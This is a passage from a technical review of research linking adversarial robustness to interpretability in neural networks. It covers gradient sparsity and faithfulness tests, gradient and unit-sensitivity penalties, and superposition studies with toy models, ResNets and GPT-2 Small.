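The theorem's training objective matches standard adversarial training only for special losses, which don't include cross-entropy, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks or budgets of a realistic fixed size. Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and publicly available ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of its entries below a fixed threshold, even at small budgets that barely affected accuracy.

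That share would also rise if every entry shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity is a better measure because it depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which such shrinking doesn't change. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the L-infinity budget, so the direction of the gradient had become sparser. Training against L2 attacks did not raise it. Srinivas and colleagues found image-like gradients in networks trained against L2 attacks, so a map can apparently resemble the object without being unusually sparse.

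### Do large gradients mark the pixels a network uses?

People can't tell from a map which pixels the network relied on, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient. They made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained new networks on each copy and compared the accuracies. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

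For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest whenever the image copies kept less than 40 per cent of their pixels. Choosing pixels at random would have been better than ranking them by gradient. For adversarially trained ResNets, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, and their advantage grew with the training budget. Among simpler networks without convolutions, ordinarily trained ones passed the test on photographs of house numbers but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

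The new networks show which pixels are informative, but the original network may have used different ones. The new networks could also learn from the shape of the selection. If a robust network's largest gradients trace the outline of a horse, a picture that keeps only those pixels shows a horse whatever their values are, and this would favour image-like maps.

A second experiment avoids both problems because the relevant pixels are known in advance. Shah and colleagues made images by stacking two blocks, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless pattern of lines, with the digit randomly at the top or the bottom. Networks classified these images almost perfectly, and blanking the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions. But ordinary networks had large gradients in both blocks, while adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit.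 When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients were also large only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage. They explain that the network has learned that either position may contain a digit, so it stays sensitive to digit-like changes in the empty one. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting where each input has ten blocks and the signal is always in just one of the first five. In this setting, a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the largest possible margin and still have a loss gradient with the same norm in all of the first five blocks.

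Leakage is one reason faithfulness and robustness might improve together. The gradient in the four empty blocks doesn't help classify the image, but an attacker can exploit it by adding a faint signal there. If training removed this gradient and left the gradient in the informative block unchanged, the L2 norm of the whole gradient would fall from 2.24c to c. Shah and colleagues don't know how adversarial training suppresses leakage in deep networks.

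### Penalising the norm and asking people

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried to improve both properties by penalising the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various fonts. The regularised networks kept much more of their accuracy under FGSM perturbations designed for other networks, but were more vulnerable to perturbations designed for them.

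A pilot study with 11 people tested whether the penalty also made the networks more interpretable. Each person saw 30 pictures that an attack had altered until a network mistook them for a particular wrong digit. Ten pictures came from attacks on an ordinary network, ten on a regularised one, and ten on a network trained by defensive distillation, a defence that relies on softened class probabilities. People named the most and second most plausible digit, or said that none was plausible.

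| Judgement | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: people chose the wrong digit too | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: people chose the wrong digit too | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

People found the regularised networks' mistakes the most reasonable, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 55 judgements, and in the "reasonable" rows the differences from the ordinary network had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if people could not recognise the picture as any digit. The attack on the handwritten digits kept changing pixels until it succeeded or reached a high limit, so a network that was harder to fool would have received more heavily altered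 pictures. These might look more like another digit, or like nothing at all, just because more of the picture had changed. Showing people equally large perturbations for every network would remove this advantage.

The study measures whether attacks produce recognisable images, not whether the maps are faithful or whether people understand any unit. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradient maps only by eye, and found those of the regularised networks smoother and easier to interpret. Their adversarially trained networks, trained only against one-step FGSM, had gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks and maps that were only slightly clearer. Small norms coincided with image-like maps here too, although the training penalty applied only to the norms.

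### Training gradients towards a target

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) added two terms to the training objective. One aligns the direction of the gradient of the correct class's score with a target map by rewarding high cosine similarity, and the other penalises the gradient's norm. The target maps came from another, already trained network. In some versions, each map was averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad that makes the map less grainy.

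To separate direction from norm, Noack and colleagues also trained networks towards shuffled target maps, whose values were the same but in random positions, and others with a penalty on the whole Jacobian and no target. These are their results for CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack, with perturbation sizes given in the column headings:

| Training | Unperturbed | L2, 80/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
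|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian penalty only | 85.4% | 59.0% | 2.5% |
| Smoothed targets from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 1.8% |
| Smoothed targets from a robust network, shuffled | 85.7% | 58.2% | 1.9% |
| Plain targets from a robust network | 85.4% | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial (the robust network itself) | 90.3% | 75.1% | 25.4% |

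Shuffled targets and the Jacobian penalty protected against the L2 attack nearly as well as the best maps, so most of that protection didn't depend on a meaningful target. The target made a large difference against the L-infinity attack, however. Gradient size can't explain this difference, because the Jacobian penalty produced smaller gradients than the target maps did but less robustness. Noack and colleagues also ran an experiment on handwritten digits in which they shuffled between 10 and 100 per cent of the pixels in each target. As they shuffled more pixels, the gradients became smaller and the network became less robust.

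This is the best evidence that the gradient's direction matters as well as its norm, but it has gaps. A smaller gradient doesn't make a label harder to change if the margin shrinks in proportion. Noack and colleagues kept the loss on unperturbed images roughly equal across the networks, which makes large differences in margin less likely, but they report only the norms of class-score gradients. The networks also matched their targets less well as the shuffling increased, so part of the damage may come from an impossible training task.

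Because the useful targets came from an adversarially trained network, they may have passed on its robustness through details that have nothing to do with how the maps look to people. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the targets, which makes them look clearer, usually helped further. On handwritten digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, a network trained on smoothed targets reached 41 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for the network that supplied the targets. But a smoothed map also contains more information about the robust network, because it averages gradients from 50 places around the image. On CIFAR-10, smoothed targets from an ordinary network were no better than shuffled ones.

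Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did not use robust networks. Their training objective rewards only the cosine similarity between the gradient of each class score and a target for that class, with no penalty on the gradient's norm. The simplest target for class t is r_t − x, where r_t is a fixed representative image of the class and x is the current image. The representative can be a single arbitrary photograph or the average of all training images in the class. A more elaborate target uses a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of class t, then subtracts the direction that makes it more probable in general, leaving the part specific to the class.

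They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training | Unperturbed | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

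Training the direction alone therefore makes a network substantially more robust, without attacks or a robust teacher. The edge experiment of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supports this conclusion. A vision transformer trained from scratch with the diffusion targets reached 61 per cent accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 43 per cent with adversarial training. The targets also raised the transformer's accuracy on unperturbed images from 80.5 to 85.8 per cent. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the targets act as a useful constraint when a flexible network has little data.

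It is less clear that the gain comes from gradients that make sense to people. A single arbitrary photograph per class produced most of the L2 robustness, though it is a poor guide to what people look for in an image. A simpler explanation is geometric. If r_t is the photograph for class t, the score −½‖x − r_t‖² has exactly the gradient r_t − x, so a network whose score gradients matched these targets in both direction and length would assign each image to the class with the nearest photograph. The boundary between two classes would be a flat plane halfway between their photographs, without the folds that bring an ordinary network's boundary close to the data. Real networks can match the targets only partly, since choosing the nearest of ten photographs classifies CIFAR-10 poorly, but even a partial match pushes them towards a smoother function.

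Ganz and colleagues illustrate the effect of a decision boundary's shape with points on a straight line in a plane. An ordinary network separated the classes perfectly, but its boundary ran so close to the line that moving a point slightly off the line changed its predicted class, and accuracy under a PGD attack was zero. When a network's gradients were trained to point towards the nearest example of the other class, the boundary was farther from the points and accuracy under the same attack was 75.5 per cent. This is a two-dimensional example of the off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe.

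It is unclear whether the gradient norms also fell, because the main results include accuracies but not norms. As in the edge experiment, the norms must at least have fallen relative to the margins. Training the gradient's direction and penalising its norm therefore both reduce the ratio of norm to margin.

### Penalising the sensitivity of every unit

For single units, the usual evidence is feature visualisation, which starts from noise or a photograph and follows the gradient of a unit's response. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks this produces recognisable patterns without the additional smoothing that ordinary networks need. Such a pattern shows that following the gradient towards a stronger response leads to something people can name, but not that they could predict the unit's response to new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that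 synthetic images help people make such predictions less than photographs do. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cautions that visualisations are the main evidence for claims about how human-like robust networks are.

Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, intervened on the units directly. They suspected that robust networks are more interpretable because of their stability under random noise, not their resistance to attacks. For each training image, their method draws five random perturbations of a fixed length ε and records how much every unit's response changes. The training loss then includes a penalty that adds up, over all layers,

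(average absolute change of the layer's units) / ε

To first order, a random perturbation of length ε in d dimensions changes a unit's response r by about 0.8 · ε‖∇r‖₂/√d on average. For small perturbations, the method therefore penalises the L2 norm of each unit's input gradient, the quantity that Klindt and colleagues correlated with interpretability.

The penalty has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. Moshe and colleagues divide each unit's change by its mean response to correct for scale, but then weight the result by the same mean response, which cancels the correction. A ReLU network can therefore shrink the responses of its hidden units and enlarge the weights that follow, which lowers the penalty without making the network more stable.

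They applied the method to two networks that classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and compared it with a Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. To score interpretability, they computed maps of pixel importance with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. One group of scores measures how little the maps change when the image changes slightly. Sparseness scores measure how few pixels the maps concentrate on, and faithfulness scores measure whether removing highly rated pixels lowers the class score. The table gives sparseness and one of the two faithfulness scores, and higher is better for both. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

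| Network and training | Unperturbed | Robust accuracy | Faithfulness | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, ordinary | 97% | 0% | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| PreResNet10, unit penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| PreResNet10, Jacobian penalty | 90% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial | 79% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 96% | 2% | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| VGG19, unit penalty | 93% | 13% | −0.08 | 0.74 |
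| VGG19, Jacobian penalty | 93% | 15% | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| VGG19, adversarial | 94% | 42% | −0.22 | 0.69 |

In the smaller network, PreResNet10, all three methods improved both robustness and faithfulness. In VGG19, adversarial training produced by far the most robust network but the least faithful maps, slightly worse even than those of the ordinary network. The unit penalty gave the most faithful maps by this score, but much less robustness to attacks than adversarial training. Moshe and colleagues would expect this if stability under noise is what matters, but they didn't report accuracy under noise. All four VGG19 faithfulness scores are negative, so none of these networks had maps that were faithful in any strong sense.

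Stronger unit penalties improved the scores but lowered accuracy. In ten-epoch runs on PreResNet10, raising the penalty weight from 60 to 1,000 increased faithfulness from 0.15 to 0.45 and reduced accuracy from 93 to 78 per cent.

The penalty acts on every unit, but all of these scores describe maps for the classifier's final answer. Moshe and colleagues didn't ask people what any unit responds to, or compute an automatic substitute such as the similarity of its preferred images. A network could have clean maps and stable units that each still respond to several unrelated things. Unlike the correlation Klindt and colleagues reported, the experiment deliberately changes how sensitive units are, but it doesn't answer their question about how interpretable those units are.

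## Do overlapping features explain both poor interpretability and poor robustness?

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, could cause both poor interpretability and poor robustness. A neuron that responds to several features is hard to interpret, and an attacker can alter one feature through small changes to the many that overlap with it. Experiments on small artificial networks support this explanation, but the evidence from real image classifiers is mixed.

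### How overlap changes a feature's gradient

Suppose a layer represents 100 features. Each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activity a_i, which is zero for most images. The layer's response is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its activity. To read out feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of this response with v_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

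a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all other features i

They call the sum interference. If all the directions are perpendicular, it is zero. The gradient of the readout with respect to the 100 activities is then 1 for feature j and 0 for the rest, so its L1 and L2 norms are both 1. Now suppose that v_j has an overlap of 0.1, positive or negative, with each of the other 99 directions. The gradient gains 99 entries of size 0.1. Its L2 norm becomes √(1 + 99 × 0.01) = 1.41, and its L1 norm becomes 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The rules that link pixel gradients to perturbations also apply to activities:

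| Change to the activities | Effect without overlap | Effect with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation s on each | s | 1.41s |
| Worst case, L2 length ε | ε | 1.41ε |
| Worst case, up to ε on each | ε | 10.9ε |

Overlap makes the readout 41 per cent more sensitive to noise, but almost eleven times as sensitive to an attacker who can change every activity a little. Superposition therefore predicts networks that are fairly robust to noise but vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

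In return, the layer can use fewer dimensions. If all the overlaps were +0.1, the directions would still need 100 dimensions, but with a suitable mix of signs, 51 are enough. In general, if n features share d dimensions, the average squared L2 norm of the readout gradients is at least n/d.

On ordinary images, interference does little harm because few features are active at once. If three other features are active at strength 1, they change feature j's readout by at most 0.3, and the next layer can remove this by subtracting 0.3 before its ReLU. An attacker who can shift every activity by 0.1 in either direction can raise the readout by 1.09, even though feature j's own activity changes by only 0.1. After the subtraction, 0.79 of that increase remains.

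Real attackers change pixels rather than activities, so what matters is the readout's pixel gradient, which is the sum of the pixel gradients of all 100 activities, weighted by the overlaps. If every feature depends on its own separate pixels, overlap still multiplies the L1 norm by 10.9. If all the features depend on the same pixels, through unrelated patterns of positive and negative weights, most of the contributions cancel and overlap multiplies the norm by only about 1.4. Features in late layers usually depend on much of the image, so the effect of overlap on pixel attacks may be far smaller than elevenfold.

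Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret because, with more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that neurons can also respond to several features when the feature directions are perpendicular, so we can't infer superposition from such responses. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions have zero overlap and each readout has a gradient norm of 1. These neurons would look uninterpretable but be no more exposed to interference than neurons that each respond to one feature.

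### Toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They noted that robust models should then perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features. But they hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

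Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and rebuilds them with a layer of ReLUs. The network represents more features when each one occurs more rarely, so the experimenter can control superposition through the data. They trained 30 such networks, varying the chance that a feature is present from 100 to 10 per cent. They attacked each network with L2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when they used the attack from the original paper.

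Vulnerability dropped temporarily where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but it may have happened because each pair has a dimension to itself and barely interferes with other features. Within a pair, activating one feature makes the readout of the other negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the other feature isn't falsely activated.

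Gorton and Lewis then tested the opposite causal direction by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, these adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks, and in the example they examined, the average interference between features was about half as large. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on how the overlaps are arranged as well as on their total amount.

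The measure of features per dimension adds up the squared weights, so it also depends on the size of the weights. Shrinking every weight by 10 per cent lowers the measure by 19 per cent without changing any angle between features. It also lowers the network's gradient by 19 per cent wherever the ReLUs are active. Adversarial training favours smaller gradients, so part of the measured drop in superposition could be due to smaller weights.

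### Robust versions of a ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis could not control the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of four stages of each network. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed these outputs more accurately for the more robust networks.

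Gorton and Lewis take a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could cause it. But a robust network may ignore fine detail, so that its responses vary along fewer dimensions and would be easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between the features. If the same features now shared fewer dimensions, the overlap could even have increased. It is also unclear which network they analysed, because they describe stages with 256 to 2,048 channels, as in a ResNet-50, while a ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.

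In another test, a PGD attack raised the average number of active autoencoder entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once. An FGSM attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis didn't report the effect of random noise of the same size, so the increase under PGD might be a response to unusual inputs in general rather than to attacks specifically.

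### Overlap between classes

Stevinson and colleagues studied a task in which the features are known. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network squeezes all the inputs into a few dimensions and then computes a score for each class. The table gives its accuracy under attack:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
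|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the classes become more crowded. The number of classes also grows along each row, which might make a network easier to attack even without overlap. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall, because accuracy was 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two dimensions.

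The perturbations that PGD found were close to the theoretical optimum, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is not very surprising, because in a linear network the optimum is the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows the gradient. The finding that attacks transfer between networks with similar overlaps is more informative. When correlations in the training data forced differently initialised networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent of attacks on one network also worked on another. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5 per cent transferred.

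For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The width of this layer affects how much the ten class directions overlap. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict how the layer's shift from the original class towards the new one should change the scores of the other eight classes. The correlation between these predictions and the effect of the pixel perturbation, estimated from the gradients, was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produced a similar pattern without a narrow layer, apparently because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

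A high correlation is hard to avoid with only two dimensions. All ten class directions lie in one plane, and a successful attack has to move the response roughly from the original class towards the new one, so the scores of the other classes have to change largely as the overlaps predict. The correlation therefore shows how an attack changes scores across classes, but not that the overlap made the network vulnerable.

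Accuracy under attack is a better test of that, and here the results are much weaker. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions and under PGD at 2/255, along with the average size of the overlap between class directions:

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
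| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that attacks don't succeed merely because a narrow layer reduces the network's capacity. If they did, accuracy under attack should fall along with clean accuracy, as accuracy on corrupted images does. But the figures are also evidence against overlap being the main cause. Reducing overlap fivefold raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack fell from 20 to about 15 per cent.

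The narrow layer affects only the last step of the network, so superposition in earlier layers may still have left these classifiers vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it probably matters more in some networks than others.

### Fragile features

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper plays on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper in which Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data rather than the representation. They argue that ordinary images contain both robust features, which survive small perturbations, and non-robust features, which help to predict the class but can be erased or reversed by a small perturbation. In one experiment, which Gorton and Lewis summarise, networks trained on attacked images labelled with the attacker's wrong classes still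 learned to classify clean images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns useful for classification.

The two accounts refer to different parts of the same gradient. A readout's pixel gradient is the sum of the feature's own gradient and the gradients of the overlapping features, weighted by their overlaps. A non-robust feature makes the first term large, and superposition adds the others. Suppose every feature's pixel gradient has an L2 norm of 20 and these gradients are perpendicular to one another. The overlap in the worked example then raises the norm of the readout's gradient from 20 to 28. Removing all the overlap would bring it back to 20, which may still be much too steep for a robust classifier.

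*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the accounts into a causal chain in which adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, which supports the view that they represent fewer features and don't just have smaller weights. However, Elimadi chose these four levels from the range where the effect appears. When features are much rarer, both kinds of network keep all of them, and when features are more common, both drop most of them.

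To find out which features disappear, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 robust features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 non-robust ones, scaled down by a factor of 5. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The result follows almost directly from these choices. The attack is limited to a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can erase it or make it appear when it is absent, and the network gains little by representing it. Ilyas and colleagues described fragile features that help to predict the class, but this network reconstructs its input rather than predicting classes. Elimadi acknowledges that the dataset only approximates their idea. The experiment shows that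 the proposed chain can occur, but not that it explains the robustness of real classifiers.

### Adversarial training that adds features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition and found that it sometimes does the opposite. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each entry's share p_i of the total activity over many images. From these shares they calculate the number of effective features:

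F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If four entries have equal shares of the activity, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one entry has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the known weights.

They adversarially trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled. With ten, it fell by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks tended to gain features. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features even on easy tasks, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In the full-width ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features,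 but the number in late layers rose to as much as four times the original. This increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues infer that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to remove features. Some results don't fit this rule. In three-class tasks, for example, mild adversarial training raised the number of features, but stronger training lowered it below the starting point.

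These findings contradict the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features, but they don't show that robust networks have more overlap. A wide layer may have room for extra features in perpendicular directions. Overlap is unavoidable only when features outnumber neurons, and Bereska and colleagues advise against treating their feature counts as absolute. F can also rise without any new features if the network uses the existing ones more evenly.

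Neurons can become harder to interpret while superposition falls, which is another reason to treat the two separately. In the same study, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced superposition, cutting the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons so that the feature survives when some are switched off.

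### Do the studies measure the same thing?

The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose each image activates 20 of a network's 50 features before adversarial training, and 10 of its 200 features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder with 16 active entries can reconstruct the network's responses only after adversarial training, so superposition has fallen by the standard of Gorton and Lewis. But if the network uses all its features equally often, the number of effective features has risen from 50 to 200, so superposition has increased fourfold by the standard of Bereska and colleagues.

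The tasks also differ. Both groups studied ResNet-18, but Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten. Under the rule that Bereska and colleagues propose, a ResNet-18 should lose features on a task as hard as ImageNet, which is what Gorton and Lewis infer from their reconstruction errors. The two results may therefore be compatible even if both measures are sound. When Bereska and colleagues computed the entropy measure and the sum of squared weights from the weights of ordinary toy models, the two agreed almost perfectly. Applying both groups' measures to the same adversarially trained classifiers would separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

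An attacker exploits the size and sign of the overlaps, which neither measure captures. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks with the same number of features per dimension, each representing three classes in two dimensions. In both, the first two class directions are perpendicular, and the third lies at 45 degrees to the first. If the third also lies at 45 degrees to the second, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 does not change the inputs of class 3. If the third points away from the second, the attack changes those inputs strongly.

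We can't measure how much features overlap in a real network without knowing what the features are, and sparse autoencoders may not identify them reliably. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Simpler representations and smaller circuits

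Even if adversarial training untangles a network's features, the computation that uses them does not necessarily become easier to understand. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training one copy of the model normally and others on inputs with worst-case perturbations of the word representations. All copies still almost always completed sentences with the correct name out of two, a standard task in interpretability research.

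The most robust copy that passed the study's checks had simpler representations. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt its responses with 2.65 per cent less error, and the name task activated 1,196 autoencoder features instead of 1,612. Elimadi then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections, that reproduces a given share of the behaviour when the rest of the network receives misleading input.

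| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed more connections to reproduce the behaviour roughly, but far fewer to reproduce it accurately. Elimadi tested only a coarse grid of circuit sizes, so models that tied may still differ slightly, but the gaps at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other robust models and with a second training text. Simpler representations therefore don't guarantee a smaller circuit at every level of accuracy. But the result supports the idea that robustness helps interpretability when the goal is to explain nearly all of the behaviour. It comes from one language-model task, and image classifiers may behave differently.

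### Monosemantic features under noise

*Beyond Interpretability* reports experiments that do the opposite, making features more interpretable and then testing robustness. The experiments start from a ResNet-18 trained without labels. One variant constrains the features to be non-negative during this training, so that each responds almost only to images of one class. Another passes the ordinary features through a sparse autoencoder. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from each set of features.

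With correct training labels, all three classifiers were between 66.2 and 66.8 per cent accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. When 90 per cent of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4 per cent with the ordinary features, 45.9 per cent with the autoencoder features and 48.1 per cent with the non-negative features. This is a large gain in robustness to wrong training labels, but that has nothing to do with how fast a response changes with the pixels.

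The advantage of the more interpretable features grew as the images got noisier. The autoencoder variant doesn't change the original network, so the pixel gradients of that network's responses stay the same, and the gain must come from the sparse code or the classifier trained on it. The autoencoder keeps only the largest entries in the code, which probably removes many small random changes, but an attacker could try to push a particular entry past the cut-off. The robustness tests in the paper cover noise, natural changes in the images, wrong labels and small training sets, but not adversarial attacks, where less overlap should make the largest difference.
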